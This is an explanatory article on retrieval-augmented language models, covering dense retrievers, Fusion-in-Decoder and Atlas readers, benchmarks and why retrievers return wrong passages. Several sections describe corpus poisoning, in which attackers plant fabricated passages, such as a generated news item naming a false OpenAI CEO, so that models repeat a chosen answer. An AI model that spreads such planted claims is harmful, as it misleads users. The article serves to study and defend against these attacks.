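# How retrieval-augmented language models respond to irrelevant, false and planted passages

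## How retrieval-augmented models find and read passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using text that a search component has just looked up. The text comes from a corpus, a large collection such as Wikipedia, a company's internal documents or pages from the web, which the system's builders have split into passages of perhaps a hundred words each. For every question, the system picks a handful of passages and gives them to the language model, which writes its answer with them as context. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), a study of attacks on such systems, lists Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity among the products that work this way. The answer depends on the retrieved passages, which may be irrelevant, false, or planted by someone who wants the model to answer wrongly.

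Without retrieval, a language model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what training has left in its weights. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) named the method and listed the problems with relying on weights alone: the model cannot easily extend or revise its knowledge, offers little insight into where an answer came from, and sometimes makes things up. Storing facts in weights also requires large models. *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) compared two models on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. A model with 11 billion parameters, answering closed-book (with no passages), got 36.6% right. Izacard and Grave's own model had 770 million parameters and got 44.1% right by reading Wikipedia passages found with a keyword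 search. Much larger models have since appeared, but the motive for retrieval has not changed much. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) still describes it as a way to answer factual questions beyond the training data, though it requires additional storage and computation.

### The retriever

The retriever selects the passages. Older retrievers match words. BM25, the standard one, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, illustrate the weakness of word matching with the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A passage about the actor Sala Baker answers it but uses the word "villain" instead of "bad guy", so a word-matching system would have trouble finding it. A dense retriever turns questions and passages into vectors (lists of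 numbers) and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. With good training, "bad guy" and "villain" get similar vectors.

The retriever that Karpukhin and colleagues built, DPR, uses two neural networks. Both start out as copies of BERT, a pretrained language model. One, the question encoder $E_Q$, turns a question $q$ into a vector of 768 numbers; the other, the passage encoder $E_P$, does the same for a passage $p$. The score of a passage is the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results:

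$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^\top E_P(p)$$

DPR computes each passage's vector independently of the question, so the system can compute all the vectors once and store them. A single network that read the question and passage together could judge the match more finely, but it would have to run over the whole corpus again for each new question. The corpus and its stored vectors make up the index. DPR's index held 21 million passages of 100 words, cut from a December 2018 copy of the English Wikipedia. Computing the vectors took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors, and arranging them for search took another 8.5 hours. A nearest-neighbour search, which finds the highest-scoring vectors without comparing the question against every passage, could then process 995 questions a second and return the 100 best passages for each.

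Training has to arrange the vectors so that a high score goes with a useful passage. Each training example consists of a question, one positive passage $p^+$ that answers it, and $n$ negative passages $p^-_1,\dots,p^-_n$ that do not. The training procedure adjusts both encoders to reduce this loss:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^-_j)}}$$

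The fraction is the positive passage's share of the total after every score is exponentiated. The loss approaches 0 as that share approaches 1. The loss is called contrastive because the positive passage only has to score higher than the negatives it is compared with.

Most of the negatives are reused from the same training batch. Karpukhin and colleagues trained on batches of 128 questions, and for each question the positive passages of the other 127 served as negatives. They also added, for each question, a passage that BM25 ranked highly but that lacked the answer. These harder negatives raised top-5 accuracy, the share of questions for which at least one of the five top-ranked passages contains the answer, from 55.8% to 65.8% on the development questions.

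DPR learns from questions that someone has already matched with passages. For Natural Questions, Karpukhin and colleagues used almost 59,000 such pairs, though 1,000 were enough to beat BM25. *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (Izacard, Caron and colleagues, 2021) describes Contriever, a retriever trained without such pairs. Contriever uses one shared encoder for questions and passages, and it trains on plain text from Wikipedia and the web. Training cuts two random stretches out of the same document and treats them as a matching pair, with stretches from other documents as the negatives. On BEIR, a benchmark of varied search tasks, Contriever found more of the relevant documents in its top 100 than BM25 did on 11 of 15 datasets. However, two stretches of the same document usually share a subject, and neither has to answer a question about it.

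### A worked example

Suppose vectors have three entries instead of 768. The first stands for *The Lord of the Rings*, the second for villains and the third for everything else. (The entries of real vectors have no such readable meaning.) The question about the bad guy has the vector (2, 1, 0), and the corpus contains four passages.

| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A. Sala Baker played the villain Sauron in the trilogy | (2, 2, 0) | 2·2 + 1·2 + 0·0 = 6 |
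| B. The trilogy's filming locations in New Zealand | (2, 0, 1) | 2·2 + 1·0 + 0·1 = 4 |
| C. Darth Vader, the villain of *Star Wars* | (0, 2, 0) | 2·0 + 1·2 + 0·0 = 2 |
| D. How to bake sourdough bread | (0, 0, 2) | 2·0 + 1·0 + 0·2 = 0 |

Systems pass the k highest-scoring passages, called the top-k, to the reader. Suppose k = 2 and the corpus has four passages. The reader receives A, which has the answer, and B, which does not. If A is deleted from the corpus and the same question is asked again, the retriever returns B and C. Neither helps, but the retriever always returns the two highest-scoring passages that remain, because the procedure has no step that lets it return nothing.

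The loss above gives a score of 4 no fixed meaning, so the drop in the best passage's score from 6 to 4 does not reveal the problem. With A as the positive passage and the other three as negatives, A's share is $e^6/(e^6+e^4+e^2+e^0)$, about 0.865, and the loss is about 0.145. Adding 10 to all four scores changes neither number, because the extra factor $e^{10}$ cancels. Training shapes the differences between passages' scores for one question. A builder can still set a minimum score by hand, but this training does not determine what it should be.

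Retrievers often return no passage that contains the answer. On the Natural Questions test set, DPR's top-20 accuracy was 78.4%, against 59.1% for BM25. Even with DPR, none of the top twenty passages contained the answer for more than a fifth of the questions.

### The reader

The reader is the language model that receives the passages and produces the answer. In the original RAG model, Lewis and colleagues paired DPR with BART, a text-generating model of 400 million parameters. The system joins each retrieved passage $z$ to the question $x$, works out how probable an answer $y$ would be given that passage, and then averages over the passages:

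$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the reader's probability for the answer, and $p_\eta$ is a weight that comes from the retriever's score. Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the reader together and left the passage vectors alone. Nobody told the model which passages to retrieve; it learned only from questions and their answers. (A variant of the model redoes the average for every word of the answer, so that different words can lean on different passages.)

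In the toy example, passages A and B have scores of 6 and 4, so if the weights over the top two passages sum to 1, A gets about 88% and B about 12%. If retrieval misses A, the top two are B and C, with scores of 4 and 2. The gap between the scores is the same, so B, the page on filming locations, now gets about 88%. Only the reader can then make up for the failed retrieval, and sometimes it does. When no retrieved passage contained the answer to a question in Natural Questions, the RAG model still answered correctly 11.8% of the time, using either parametric knowledge or clues in the passages that didn't state the answer outright.

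Other readers take in several passages together. The simplest method, and the usual one with current language models, is to put the question and all the passages in the prompt as one long input. Fusion-in-Decoder, designed by Izacard and Grave, encodes each passage separately and combines the encoded passages in the decoder, the part of the network that writes the answer. *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) later adopted this design. RETRO, introduced in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021), attends to the retrieved text from layers inside the network as it predicts the next words.

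### Irrelevant, false and planted passages

An irrelevant passage is one that does not help to answer the question. If the question is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the answer is Sam Altman, a description of how the company trains its models is irrelevant. Some irrelevant passages do more harm than others. A true report that Satya Nadella, the CEO of Microsoft, has announced an investment in OpenAI does not answer the question either, but it contains a name close to the words "CEO" and "OpenAI". Such a passage is a distractor, meaning that it looks relevant and tends to lead the reader to a wrong answer.

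A false passage states a wrong answer, whatever the reason. For example, a blogger might write in good faith that Elon Musk is OpenAI's CEO. False passages also include out-of-date ones, which were correct when written but are wrong by the time the system retrieves them.

A planted passage is one that an attacker has added to the corpus to get it retrieved or to change an answer. For this same question, Zou and colleagues chose "Tim Cook" as the target answer and had GPT-4 write a short news item in which Cook leaves Apple to run OpenAI. An attacker could get such a text into a corpus by editing Wikipedia or putting up a website, and an insider could add it to a company's files. Corpus poisoning means adding planted passages while leaving the retriever and the reader unchanged.

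An honest mistake and a planted lie can be identical word for word, in which case the model reading them has no way to treat them differently. But an attacker can also tune the wording to the retriever and post five versions to crowd everything else out of the top-k, which a blogger who mistakenly names the wrong CEO does not do.

### What counts as a robust answer

*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for retrieval-augmented systems, defines robustness in two parts. If the model answers a question correctly without retrieval, it should still answer correctly whether the retrieved passage is correct, incorrect or irrelevant. If the model cannot answer without retrieval, it should answer correctly when it receives a correct passage and otherwise decline to answer.

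One of the main reasons for retrieving passages is to update a model's knowledge without retraining it. Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 world leaders whose offices had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, using questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" With an index built from the 2016 Wikipedia, the model named the 2016 leader 70% of the time and the 2018 leader 4% of the time. With the 2018 index and no retraining, it named the old leader 12% of the time and the new one 68% of the time. The model's answers were up to date because they followed the retrieved passages. A model that followed passages this readily would also repeat false claims from any forgery that reached the index.

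A knowledge conflict occurs when a retrieved passage contradicts an answer stored in the model's weights. For example, the two might give different names for the president of Peru. If there has been an election since training, the model should follow the passage, but if the passage is fake, it should keep the stored name. The RARE criterion separates these cases by whether the stored answer is correct, which an evaluator can look up in the answer key. The model has no answer key, only the stored name and the passage that contradicts it, so a fixed policy of always or never following the passage gets one of the two cases wrong.

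The second half of the definition is even harder to meet. It requires a model with no knowledge of the subject to decline to answer when the only passage it is given is false. Such a model cannot tell a well-written false passage from a correct one without further evidence, such as other passages or information about the source.

Zeng and colleagues did not test that demand. They reworded passages, deleted the answer from them, or used whatever real retrievers returned, but they inserted no false statements. Their scores therefore measure how models handle missing answers more than how they handle wrong ones. Even without inserted false statements, nine models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.42 and 0.57 overall, where 1 would mean ideal behaviour on every test.

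### Datasets and measures

Studies in this area often use two question sets. For *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) collected real Google searches, such as "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", and had annotators mark the answer ("jet-black") on a Wikipedia page. Retrieval research uses an open version, in which the system gets only the question and has to find the page itself. This version keeps only answers of up to five tokens (words or pieces of words). For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) took about 95,000 questions and answers from trivia and quiz-league websites, such as "Who wrote the novel The Eagle Has Landed?" (Jack Higgins), and gathered supporting documents afterwards. The quiz writers had not seen those documents, so their questions are often worded differently from the text that contains the answer.

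The usual score on both is exact match (EM), the share of questions for which the model's answer is identical to one on a list of accepted answers, ignoring capitalization, articles, punctuation and extra spaces. EM is easy to compute but strict. It suits models that have learned to reply with a bare name and unfairly penalizes those that give longer replies. Zou and colleagues point out that it treats "Sam Altman" and "The CEO of OpenAI is Sam Altman" as different answers. The accepted answers are also open to dispute. Kwiatkowski and colleagues put the precision of the short answers in Natural Questions at 84%, based on an expert review of a sample.

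Attacks are measured by the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the attack achieves its aim, but papers define that aim differently. Zou and colleagues count a success when the model's output contains the attacker's chosen answer. This check can overcount, since it includes replies that mention the answer only to reject it. On Natural Questions with GPT-4 as the reader, it gave 97% for one version of their attack, while human judges found 92%. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, count a success when at least one planted passage is among the top-k retrieved, whatever the model answers. The two measures can give very different results. When Zou and colleagues ran the attack of Zhong and colleagues on Natural Questions, its planted passages took up nearly all the retrieved places, but the model gave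 the attacker's answer to only 1% of the questions.

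## Why dense retrievers return the wrong passages

A dense retriever can return the wrong passages even when nobody has tampered with the corpus. It scores each passage by how close the passage's vector is to the question's vector, without checking whether the passage contains the answer. Passages that answer the question usually score well, but so do passages that mention the same people or use the same words without answering it.

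Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, measured how much the presence of an answer affects a document's score. For each of 250 questions, they prepared two versions of a document, one with the answer and one without. For "What is the sister city of Leonessa?", one version opens by saying that Leonessa is twinned with the French town of Gonesse. The other opens with a sentence about where in Italy Leonessa is, and the rest of the text is the same. On average, Contriever scored the version without the answer higher. It was trained on pairs of passages from the same document, which does not teach it to rank an answer above other text about Leonessa. The Dragon retrievers, which were trained on labelled search queries, scored the version with the answer higher, but the answer often affected the score less than superficial features such as length.

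Training a model for retrieval also seems to make it lose some factual knowledge. In *Fact Or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) compared 12 embedding models, which compute the vectors in newer dense retrievers, with the language models they came from. Every embedding model scored 12 to 43 percentage points lower than its original language model on a benchmark of factual accuracy. When GPT-4.1 reworded the correct options without changing their truth, more than two-thirds of the previously correct choices became wrong, which suggests that those choices had depended more on wording than on fact.

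### How often the answer is missing

DPR's top 20 passages contained no answer for 21.6% of the test questions in Natural Questions, and taking 100 passages cut that share only to 14.6%. In *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021) repeated the measurements with their own code, using a version of DPR trained on several question sets. They confirmed the DPR results but got better ones for BM25 than Karpukhin and colleagues had. They also tried a hybrid that ranks passages by a weighted sum of their DPR and BM25 scores.

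| Retriever, on Natural Questions | Top-20 accuracy | Left without an answer | Top-100 accuracy | Left without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, original study | 59.1% | 40.9% | 73.7% | 26.3% |
| BM25, replication | 62.9% | 37.1% | 78.3% | 21.7% |
| DPR, original study | 78.4% | 21.6% | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| DPR, replication | 79.5% | 20.5% | 86.1% | 13.9% |
| Hybrid, replication | 82.6% | 17.4% | 88.6% | 11.4% |

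The hybrid performs better because the two methods find different passages. Of all the passages on either method's top-20 list, 6.1% were on both, which is two or three passages.

All these figures somewhat overstate how well the retrievers perform, because any passage containing the answer string counts as correct. If the answer is "1920", a passage that mentions 1920 for an unrelated reason counts too.

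### Rare names

DPR loses its lead over BM25 and falls far behind on questions about obscure people and places. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) turned facts from the database Wikidata into simple questions of 24 kinds, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" BM25's top-20 accuracy on these questions was 72.0%, and DPR's was 49.7%. BM25 scored 75.3% on birthplaces and DPR scored 25.4%. On questions about who someone's child is, BM25 scored 85.0% and DPR 19.2%. Training DPR on four question sets instead of one raised its average only to 56.7%.

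A rare name is close to an ideal keyword for BM25 because few passages contain it. A dense retriever has to fit the name into one vector along with everything else in the passage. Sciavolino and colleagues sorted names by how many Wikipedia links point to them and found that DPR did well on the most common names but quickly got worse as they became rarer. BM25's accuracy depended less on how common the name was.

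Unfamiliar kinds of question were also part of the problem. Further training on birthplace questions raised DPR's accuracy on them from 25.4% to 73.9%, although the training and test questions had no names in common. Training on "What is the birthplace of...?" worked just as well for questions phrased as "Where was... born?" Updating only the passage encoder raised accuracy to 72.8%, compared with 45.4% for updating only the question encoder, so most of the problem was in the stored passage vectors. The vectors of passages that answer birthplace questions had been bunched together, which made them hard to tell apart by dot product, and the extra training spread them out.

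This repair takes a lot of computation, because a new passage encoder means recomputing the whole index. Training DPR on birthplace questions alone also lowered its accuracy on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%, and its average over all 24 kinds of question reached only 56.2%.

### Unfamiliar subjects

A retriever that works well on one kind of text can fail on another. In *BEIR*, Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) tested ten retrieval systems, most of them not trained on any of the test data, on 18 datasets that included medicine, finance, news and tweets. They measured performance with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant documents nearer the top of the first ten results. On average, DPR scored 47.7% below BM25, and two later dense retrievers, ANCE and TAS-B, scored 7.4% and 2.8% below it. Yet ANCE and TAS-B beat BM25 on MS MARCO, the large set of search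 queries and matching passages they were trained on, scoring 0.388 and 0.408 against BM25's 0.228.

Some of the gap arose because annotators for such tests judge only the documents that earlier search systems found, and the scoring treats everything else as irrelevant. In TREC-COVID, a collection of publications about COVID-19, annotators had not judged 14.4% of ANCE's top ten results, against 6.4% of BM25's. After Thakur and colleagues judged the missing documents, ANCE's score rose from 0.654 to 0.735, overtaking BM25's, which rose from 0.656 to 0.668. DPR's score rose from 0.332 to 0.445, still far behind.

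Newer embedding models have greatly reduced this weakness. *The Fusion Tax* (2026) gives scores for Qwen3-Embedding, a 2025 model, on seven of the BEIR datasets. On all seven, the model scores higher than both BM25 and DPR did in 2021.

| Dataset | BM25 | DPR | Qwen3-Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID (COVID-19 papers) | 0.656 | 0.332 | 0.892 |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 0.236 | 0.112 | 0.467 |
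| ArguAna (arguments) | 0.315 | 0.175 | 0.674 |
| SciDocs (scientific citations) | 0.158 | 0.077 | 0.227 |
| Quora (duplicate questions) | 0.789 | 0.248 | 0.872 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.665 | 0.318 | 0.699 |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 0.325 | 0.189 | 0.355 |

The lead over BM25 is small on the last two datasets. The BEIR datasets have also been public since 2021, and Weller, Boratko and colleagues warn in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) that models often overfit to the queries in academic benchmarks. A company's internal documents may be a harder test.

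### Short passages, early mentions and matching words

Fayyaz and colleagues also compared pairs of documents that both contained the answer but differed in one feature unrelated to whether they answered the question. The retrievers scored a document higher when it contained only the answer sentence than when more text followed that sentence. They also gave higher scores when the answer sentence came at the start of a document rather than the end, and when the document repeated the subject's name.

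Spelling had a similar effect. For the question "When was Seyhun born?", a document that used the name "Seyhun" outscored one about the same architect that called him "Houshang Seyhoun". In another case, "Esteban Gomez" failed to match "Estevao Gomes". A user who misspells a name, or uses a different version of it than the corpus does, can therefore miss the right passage, even though dense retrieval is supposed to be good at tolerating different wording.

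Dense retrievers may prefer short text because unrelated sentences in a longer passage dilute the one that matters. A typical dense retriever represents the whole passage as a single vector, either by averaging the vectors of all its words or by taking the vector at one special position. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a "granularity dilemma", in which an embedding has to match the overall meaning of a text and also keep its important details. Of 60 retrieval failures that Fayyaz and colleagues examined, 33 involved a long document.

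Training can affect whether a dense retriever favors short or long documents. On TREC-COVID, the documents TAS-B retrieved had a median length of 10 words, compared with 160 for ANCE. Thakur and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss functions used in training.

Fayyaz and colleagues tested these features together by pairing a document that contains the answer with a "foil" that has the features without the answer. For the question "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", the foil repeats the game's title twice and adds that the game received mixed reviews. The other document states that Ubisoft published the game, but in the middle of eight sentences about a town in Nigeria. Contriever scored the document with the answer higher in 0.4% of 250 such pairs, and Dragon+ in 1.2%. ReasonIR-8B, a much larger retriever from 2025, did so in 8.0%. These results show that the other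 features together can easily outweigh the answer, but they overstate how often retrieval fails on ordinary text, because real passages seldom switch between unrelated topics in this way.

GPT-4o had no such trouble with the Nigerian town. Given the document with the answer, it got 93.6% of the questions right, and the smaller GPT-4o mini got 88.0%. Given the foil, the models were slightly less accurate than with no document, because they sometimes replied that the document did not contain the information. Fayyaz and colleagues then added a false sentence to the foil, naming Electronic Arts as the publisher. Five of the six retrievers ranked this false passage above the true one every time, and the sixth did so in 98.8% of cases. The paper reports that the GPT models performed 34% worse with the false passage than with no document.

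A system can also try to avoid these biases by changing the question before it searches. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, tested this on six retrievers published between 2021 and 2023. They measured each bias with a t-statistic, the average difference in score between paired documents divided by the standard error of that difference. Having a language model reword the question cut the average t-statistic from 8.72 to 4.02. But on the foil test, a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO stayed at 0.8%, and another retriever, COCO-DR, rose only from 2.0% to 3.6%. The reworded questions had made the scores noisier, which increases the standard error and so lowers the t-statistic, even if the retriever favours the same documents as before.

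HyDE did better, raising COCO-DR to 20.0% and Contriever to 4.0%. In this method, a language model writes an imaginary passage that answers the question, and the system searches with that passage's vector. COCO-DR reached 26.0% when Goyal and colleagues first trained the language model on the source document, but a working system could not do this before finding the document. Neither study covers Qwen3-Embedding or other leading embedding models, so how far those models share the biases is unknown.

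### What a vector of fixed size cannot return

Better training can't remove every error, because the number of entries in a vector limits which sets of passages a retriever can return. Suppose that vectors have two entries and the corpus has four passages, each describing one person's hobbies. Their vectors point in the four compass directions:

- Anna: (0, 1)
- Ben: (1, 0)
- Carla: (0, −1)
- David: (−1, 0)

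For a question with the vector (x, y), Anna scores y, Ben x, Carla −y and David −x. If only Anna and Carla like chess, the retriever should return both of them for "Who likes chess?" But at least one of y and −y is zero or less, and at least one of x and −x is zero or more. So Anna and Carla can never both outscore Ben and David, whatever the question's vector is. Of the six possible pairs, the retriever can return only the four whose vectors are next to each other on the circle. Moving the vectors around the circle does not make more pairs possible. If the vectors have a third entry, they can point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and all six pairs become possible.

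Weller and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose that a corpus has $n$ passages, that all vectors have length 1 and $d$ entries, and that for every possible set of $k$ passages there must be some question vector that returns it. Suppose too that each passage in the set must outscore every passage outside it by at least $2\gamma$. Then

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}, \quad\text{so}\quad d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

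The left side of the first inequality is the number of possible sets. The proof takes two different sets, $S$ and $T$, with question vectors $u_S$ and $u_T$. Some passage $i$ is only in $S$, and some passage $j$ is only in $T$. Passage $i$ must score at least $2\gamma$ higher than $j$ with $u_S$, and at least $2\gamma$ lower with $u_T$. Adding the two conditions gives $(u_S-u_T)\cdot(v_i-v_j) \ge 4\gamma$, where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the passages' vectors. Since $v_i-v_j$ has a length of at most 2, the two question vectors must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Every set therefore needs its own question vector, and at most $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ vectors this far apart fit in $d$ dimensions.

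With a required gap of 0.2 between scores, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, the vectors for a corpus of a million passages need at least 12 dimensions for k = 2, 425 for k = 100 and 3,296 for k = 1,000. Most question-answering systems are not close to this limit. DPR's vectors have 768 dimensions, and the formula requires at least 123 for 21 million passages and k = 20.

But the formula gives only a minimum, and the real requirement is higher. Weller and colleagues also ran an experiment without text, adjusting the vectors directly until every pair of passages was the top-2 result for some question. Extrapolating from small collections, they estimated that at 768 dimensions this method would stop working at about 1.7 million passages, far fewer than Wikipedia provides. In a larger collection, the retriever could not return some pairs as its top two results, though users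 might never ask a question that needs one of those pairs.

Their dataset LIMIT expresses the problem in plain language, with 50,000 short documents that list what people like and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?" Each question has two correct documents. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100, while BM25 came close to a perfect score. In a version with only 46 documents, the best embedding model found less than 60% of the correct ones in its top two. The theorem doesn't account for that failure, because Weller and colleagues could solve the small version with 12-dimensional vectors that they adjusted directly. Training on similar examples barely helped, so unfamiliar text doesn't explain the failure either. Real embedding models evidently use their dimensions much less efficiently than the mathematics allows.

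Word matching is not a general solution. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25, a word-matching method, scored more than 89% lower, and Qwen3's embedding model scored 38.9% lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered all 1,000 questions in the original small version when given the questions and all 46 documents in a single prompt.

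A model that is too slow to read millions of passages for each question can still reorder the candidates that a faster method has found. In the BEIR tests, a small model reordered BM25's top 100 results by reading each one together with the question, which improved on BM25 by 11% on average. This took 450 milliseconds per query, compared with 14 to 20 for the dense retrievers.

### Hard negatives and better distractors

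Retrievers learn to tell an answer from a near miss only if their training includes near misses. Under DPR's loss, the gradient on a negative passage's score equals that passage's share of the exponentiated scores. In the earlier example about *The Lord of the Rings*, that share is 0.117 for B (the filming locations), 0.016 for C (Darth Vader) and 0.002 for D (sourdough). If D is the only negative, the loss is only about 0.0025, so training barely changes the scores, even though B still scores close to the answer. Adding B as a negative raises the loss, and training then lowers B's score relative to the answer's.

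DPR's BM25 negatives mainly improved the ranking near the top of the list. They raised top-5 accuracy by ten points, top-20 accuracy by five and top-100 accuracy by less than two. Adding a second BM25 negative per question brought no further gain. ANCE takes its negatives from its own index and updates them during training, so it trains on the passages it currently ranks too high. Some negatives may be mislabelled. DPR's BM25 negatives are passages that lack the answer string, but some may give the answer in other words.

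Even with this training, a better retriever still returns as many passages. In BEIR's version of Natural Questions, annotators marked an average of 1.2 documents per question as relevant, so about 18 or 19 of the top 20 places go to documents they didn't mark. A weak retriever may fill some of these places with passages on unrelated topics, which a reader can easily disregard. A stronger one fills them with passages that resemble the question more closely. If someone asks who runs OpenAI, it will return fewer articles about unrelated companies and more about OpenAI's investors, including the article that names Satya Nadella as a CEO.

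## Fusion-in-Decoder and Atlas: reading many passages together

Even a good retriever fills most of its list with passages that do not answer the question, so the reader has to find the few that do. Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), from 2020, can read a hundred passages for one question. Atlas, from 2022, uses the same kind of reader and trains the retriever along with it. Both are small by current standards, but researchers still use FiD for comparison, as in *URAG* (2026), a benchmark for retrieval-augmented models.

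### How Fusion-in-Decoder works

FiD starts from T5, a pretrained language model with two parts. The encoder turns the input into vectors, one for each token, and the decoder writes the output token by token while drawing on those vectors. FiD answers a question in four steps:

1. A retriever such as DPR or BM25 supplies up to 100 passages.
2. FiD makes a separate input from each passage, consisting of the question, the title of the article and the passage itself.
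3. The encoder processes each input alone, so a passage's vectors reflect the question and that passage but none of the others.
4. FiD joins all the vectors into one long sequence, and the decoder writes the answer while attending to the whole sequence.

Attending means taking a weighted sum. For each token it writes, the decoder gives every position $n$ in the sequence a weight $\alpha_n$. The weights sum to 1, and the decoder's next step uses

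$$y = \sum_{n} \alpha_n v_n$$

where $v_n$ is a vector computed from the encoder's output at that position. A passage whose tokens get almost no weight has almost no influence on the answer.

Encoding the passages separately saves a lot of computation because an encoder compares every token of its input with every other token. Izacard and Grave cut each input to 250 tokens, which means 62,500 comparisons per passage and 6.25 million for 100 passages. A single input of 25,000 tokens would need 625 million. The decoder still attends to all 25,000 positions, but total computation grows in proportion to the number of passages instead of its square.

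The drawback is that the encoder cannot compare passages. If one passage names Sam Altman as OpenAI's CEO and another names Tim Cook, only the decoder processes the two together. The decoder also receives no scores from the retriever, unlike the original RAG model, which weights each passage by its score. The order of the passages makes no difference either, as Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024) point out in *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*. The retriever's ranking therefore determines which 100 passages the model reads, but not how much attention the decoder gives each one.

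The larger, 770-million-parameter FiD model scored 51.4% exact match on Natural Questions, compared with 44.5% for RAG and 41.5% for DPR with its own reader. When Izacard and Grave increased the number of passages from 10 to 100, the smaller, 220-million-parameter model improved by 3.5% on Natural Questions and 6% on TriviaQA. Most readers that copy an answer out of a passage had stopped improving at 10 to 20 passages. The extra answers in the longer list evidently helped FiD more than the extra irrelevant passages hurt it.

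But FiD has to learn to handle long lists of passages. A model that Izacard and Grave trained with 5 passages per question and tested with 100 scored 37.8%, while one trained and tested with 100 scored 46.5%. Training the first model for another 1,000 steps with 100 passages raised its score to 45.0%. Besides being longer, a list of 100 passages usually has a smaller share of relevant ones than a list of 5, because relevant passages tend to be near the top.

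### Training on better or worse passages

Akimoto and colleagues separated the two by training the smaller FiD model on passage lists they built themselves. They counted a passage as relevant if it contained an accepted answer and a question-answering model could extract that answer from it, and as irrelevant if it contained no accepted answer. In one experiment, every list had ten passages, and the number of relevant ones varied. The table shows exact match on Natural Questions.

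| Relevant passages in training (of 10) | Tested with 1 relevant | Tested with 2 relevant | Tested with 3 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.8% | 82.9% | 88.6% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 85.5% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 53.9% | 83.4% | 93.0% |
| Equal mix of 1, 2 and 3 | 68.3% | 84.6% | 90.7% |

The scores are high partly because every list contained an answer. Each model did best on the kind of list it had trained on. With one relevant passage, the model trained on three scored 15.9 points below the best model, but with three relevant passages, the model trained on one scored only 4.4 points below the best. The model trained on a mix scored at most 2.3 points below the best in any column. When Akimoto and colleagues kept the share of relevant passages fixed and changed the length of the list, the effect was smaller and showed no consistent trend.

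The models differed in how they spread their attention. Akimoto and colleagues added up the attention that relevant passages received when the decoder wrote the first token of the answer. In a test with 3 relevant passages among 60, even attention would give the relevant ones 5%. In the ninth of the decoder's twelve layers, the model trained with one relevant passage in ten gave them 21.8%, and the model trained with three in ten gave them 11.3%. Training with fewer relevant passages had made the first model more selective. Akimoto and colleagues suspect that this selectivity hurts performance when many passages are relevant, because the model misses some that it needs.

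To test whether attention caused the differences in accuracy, the researchers forced each model to give an irrelevant passage the same attention as a relevant one, a tenth as much, or none. The models' scores moved closer together when they all had the same attention pattern, so attention explains at least part of the differences.

A working system can't use this intervention, because it doesn't know which passages are relevant. Akimoto and colleagues therefore proposed a remedy that only makes attention more or less even. If passage $i$ receives a total share $c_i$ of the attention in some layer, its new share is

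$$w_i = \frac{c_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j c_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose two passages receive 90% and 10%. With $T = 2$, the ratio of 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1, giving shares of 75% and 25%. With $T = 0.5$, the ratio becomes 81 to 1. Akimoto and colleagues chose $T$ on half of the test questions and measured accuracy on the other half. The adjustment improved models on lists that differed from their training lists, and models trained on poorer lists needed a higher $T$. It requires no retraining, but choosing $T$ requires some questions with known answers from the new setting. *ReFilter* (2026) describes a more elaborate method that filters and merges the retrieved text token by token inside the model and stays accurate when retrieval is noisy.

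These experiments used only the 220-million-parameter model and questions whose answers appear word for word in a passage. They did not test false passages. A news item that names Tim Cook as OpenAI's CEO would count as irrelevant by the definition above because it lacks the accepted answer. But it looks like a passage that answers the question, so a model that has learned to pick out such passages may well attend to it.

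### How the reader trains the retriever in Atlas

FiD takes its passages from a separate retriever that gets no feedback from the reader. Atlas trains the retriever and reader together. Its retriever is initialized from Contriever, and its reader is a T5 model with the FiD architecture and up to 11 billion parameters. Atlas needs only questions and answers for this training, not the questions already matched with passages that DPR needed, because the reader provides a signal about which passages helped.

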